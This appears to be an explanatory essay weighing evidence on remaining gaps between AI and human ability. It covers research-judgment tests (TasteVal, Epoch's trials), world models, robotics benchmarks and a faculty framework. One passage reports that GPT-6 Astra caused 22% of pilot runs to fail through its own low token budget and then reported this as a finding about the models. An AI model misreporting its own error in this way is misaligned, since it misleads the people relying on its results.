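Researchers need to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two skills on eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as choosing training data. The model being tested designed the experiments and another model coded and ran them, so bad programming didn't count against the tested model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

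Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since.

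However, the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can diverge because research has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, gaining 0.1 each time the computing time doubles. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, but it scores only 1.1 after 40. A model that is always 0.2 ahead has a multiplier of 4 and scores 1.2 after 40. The multiplier can therefore rise rapidly while the results improve modestly.

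None of the 540 classified model submissions in Jaffe and Sherburn's study contained an invented idea, meaning a structural component that didn't already exist in the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the test can't show whether AI is worse than people at invention. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a method. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent something that works, or these problems don't reward invention.

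### Epoch's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a human employee. The 11 tasks in that round ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

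These findings seem to conflict with TasteVal because the two tests set different thresholds. In TasteVal, an AI beats the best expert by finding a good solution with less computing, even if it makes many mistakes along the way. To pass an Epoch task, it has to meet every requirement. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would send back work that met 65% of the requirements, and that the missing 35% may well be the hardest.

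TasteVal also shows the model its score, so a model that has a bad idea can see that it scored badly and try something else. GPT-6 Astra had no such score in one of Epoch's tasks, where it ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models, when the fault was in its own setup.

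Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of this feedback by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and it may exaggerate the models' disadvantage because the human experts could see their scores. If the true effect is a halving, though, the three-month trend would make up for it in three months, so the lack of a clear score probably isn't the whole explanation.

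Another reason may be that TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't have to choose one. In *TASTE*, a separate test, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked whether they preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Since guessing gives 50%, the model was a little over a third of the way from chance to the human level. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a model would also score lower for having a better idea than theirs.

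Epoch's result is also slightly worse for AI because Epoch removes tasks that AI can do. Before the October round, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. AI will never pass a task on a test that keeps only the tasks it fails, however many jobs it takes over. Forecasters should therefore count the tasks removed as well as the scores on those that remain.

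Other evidence from real work shows a large gap that is closing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. Epoch AI has warned that the tasks in such economic tests are too self-contained to indicate full automation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

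The models are still weak at judging which results are real. In TasteVal, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Like GPT-6 Astra with its token budget, it was too ready to treat an accident as a discovery. Developers may be able to fix this fairly easily by instructing or training models to repeat their experiments. Choosing important problems would be harder to train because it may take years to find out which choices were good.

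### The case for world models

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, and that making them larger won't supply it. What they need, in his view, is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the AI does something:

next state = f(present state, action)

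An AI with a good world model could plan by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. For example, a robot could work out how to lift a glass without breaking many through trial and error. In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed training such models to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will move are impossible to predict and irrelevant to a robot driving past.

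One of his arguments is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough. But counting bytes is a crude way to measure information, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. Children born blind receive far fewer bytes and still learn how the physical world works, largely by touch. Leading models also now train on images as well as text.

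His other well-known argument is that errors accumulate. If a language model has a probability e of going wrong with each token, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. But models that reason step by step notice and correct some of their mistakes, and outside checks can catch others. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, where a computer checked each step of reasoning that AI had helped to produce. That work had to be correct throughout, so AI could hardly have contributed to it if errors could never be corrected.

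GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against the claim that language models can't form world models. ARC Prize found that the model recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own, then used them to plan several moves ahead. LeCun could fairly reply that a grid puzzle is far simpler than a kitchen, where objects slip, bend and hide one another. So the dispute is more about whether a language model can form a world model good enough for physical work.

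### How far robots have to go

LeCun often compares AI with a teenager who learns to drive in about twenty hours and a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table without special training. These thresholds are informal but testable, like Wozniak's coffee test.

In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, a world model of the type he had proposed. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. Even at 80% per object, a robot would clear 15 objects from a table without a mistake in only about 4% of attempts, though a good robot would detect a failure and try again. Late in 2025, the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household chores, scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores.

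These results show that the gap was large and measurable in 2025, but they are a poor guide to its size in December 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 63% in less than half a year, so robotics results from 2025 may be well out of date. The robotics results also come from different tests, so we can't extrapolate a trend from one to another.

LeCun's proposal is one of several routes. Some companies extend models that handle language and images to also produce robot movements, and others train models to generate realistic video of what happens next. The routes differ in what they predict, but they all need robot hands that are dexterous and durable enough, and data on touch and movement, which is much scarcer than text. Their chances of success are therefore linked by the test for independent routes, since a cheap way to collect robot data would help all of them.

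AGI may not need physical skill. *A Definition of AGI* scores only cognitive abilities, and an AI can do mathematics or write software without hands. If such an AI could speed up robotics research, physical skill might arrive after AGI and partly because of it. But physical skill is necessary if the definition of AGI includes work such as plumbing and nursing.

### Gaps that a list of human faculties might miss

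Someone has already listed each of these candidates. Checking AI against everything the human mind does might reveal gaps that nobody has listed. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a list of human mental faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (which includes speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The researchers want to test AI systems on each faculty and compare them with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

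The list is useful for finding abilities that nobody has tested well. The researchers say that existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a lack of reported weaknesses in one of these areas is weak evidence that there are none. The mistakes in Epoch's pilot experiment and in TasteVal look like failures of metacognition, because in both cases the model didn't check whether its own procedure had produced the result.

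The DeepMind researchers also drew on studies of patients for their list, not only on differences between people's test scores. Those differences can't reveal an ability that everybody has to the same degree. For example, no ordinary intelligence test checks whether people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, an ability GPT-6 Astra lacked on the standard harness. Patient studies can help reveal such abilities because some people with brain damage lose abilities that everybody else has.

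But some gaps may have no human counterpart. The researchers expect that AI will turn out to have cognitive processes that people lack, and those processes could fail in ways no psychologist has had reason to study. Unreliability is one such failure that a human-based framework can miss. The framework treats variation between repeated attempts mainly as noise that makes a system's ability harder to estimate, whereas *Humanity's First Exam* measures that variation as a weakness. Kelly and colleagues found the weakness by collecting embarrassing mistakes, which requires no theory of the mind.

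A system might also do well on every faculty and still fail at a job that combines them, just as clear glass was not enough for Corning until it had dealt with the losses at the boundary between core and cladding. The DeepMind researchers therefore say that tests of faculties can't replace tests on complete, real tasks. They also leave out response speed and propensities such as willingness to take risks, though a company might reject a highly capable AI because of either one.

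Comparing AI with people on every faculty can produce false gaps too. One profile in the framework describes a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do that. They are correlated, so the real share is higher, but most working adults would still fall below the median on at least one. An AI that also fell below the median on some faculty could be as employable as they are.

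A list based on human abilities can show that a known ability is weak or untested in AI, but it can't show that the list is complete. Trials on real work and collections of failures can reveal gaps the list omits, but only after somebody has built a system that fails.

| Candidate | Threshold | Measured gap | Trend | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in unfamiliar environments | Median human number of actions per level | Almost none on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning state kept; 37 points short of a full score without it; unknown in open-ended settings | From under 1% to 63% on the standard setup within 2026 | Notes, retained reasoning and custom code; all rely on inferring the rules |
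| Reliability and visual perception | Depends on the job; about one error in 2,000 steps for some long ones | Top models average 86% when they must be consistent; most errors are visual | None yet on *Humanity's First Exam* | Longer reasoning helps with text but much less with pictures; better visual training and image tools are fairly separate |
| Research judgment | Best expert's efficiency in TasteVal; every requirement in Epoch's tasks | None in TasteVal; no model met Epoch's standard | Efficiency doubles every 3 months, quality of results every 14.6 | Repeating experiments is easy to teach; choosing problems gives slow feedback |
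| Understanding of the physical world | Informal, such as clearing a table or making coffee in a strange kitchen | Large in 2025; not established for late 2026 | No comparable series | World models, video models and extended language models; all need robot data and good hands |
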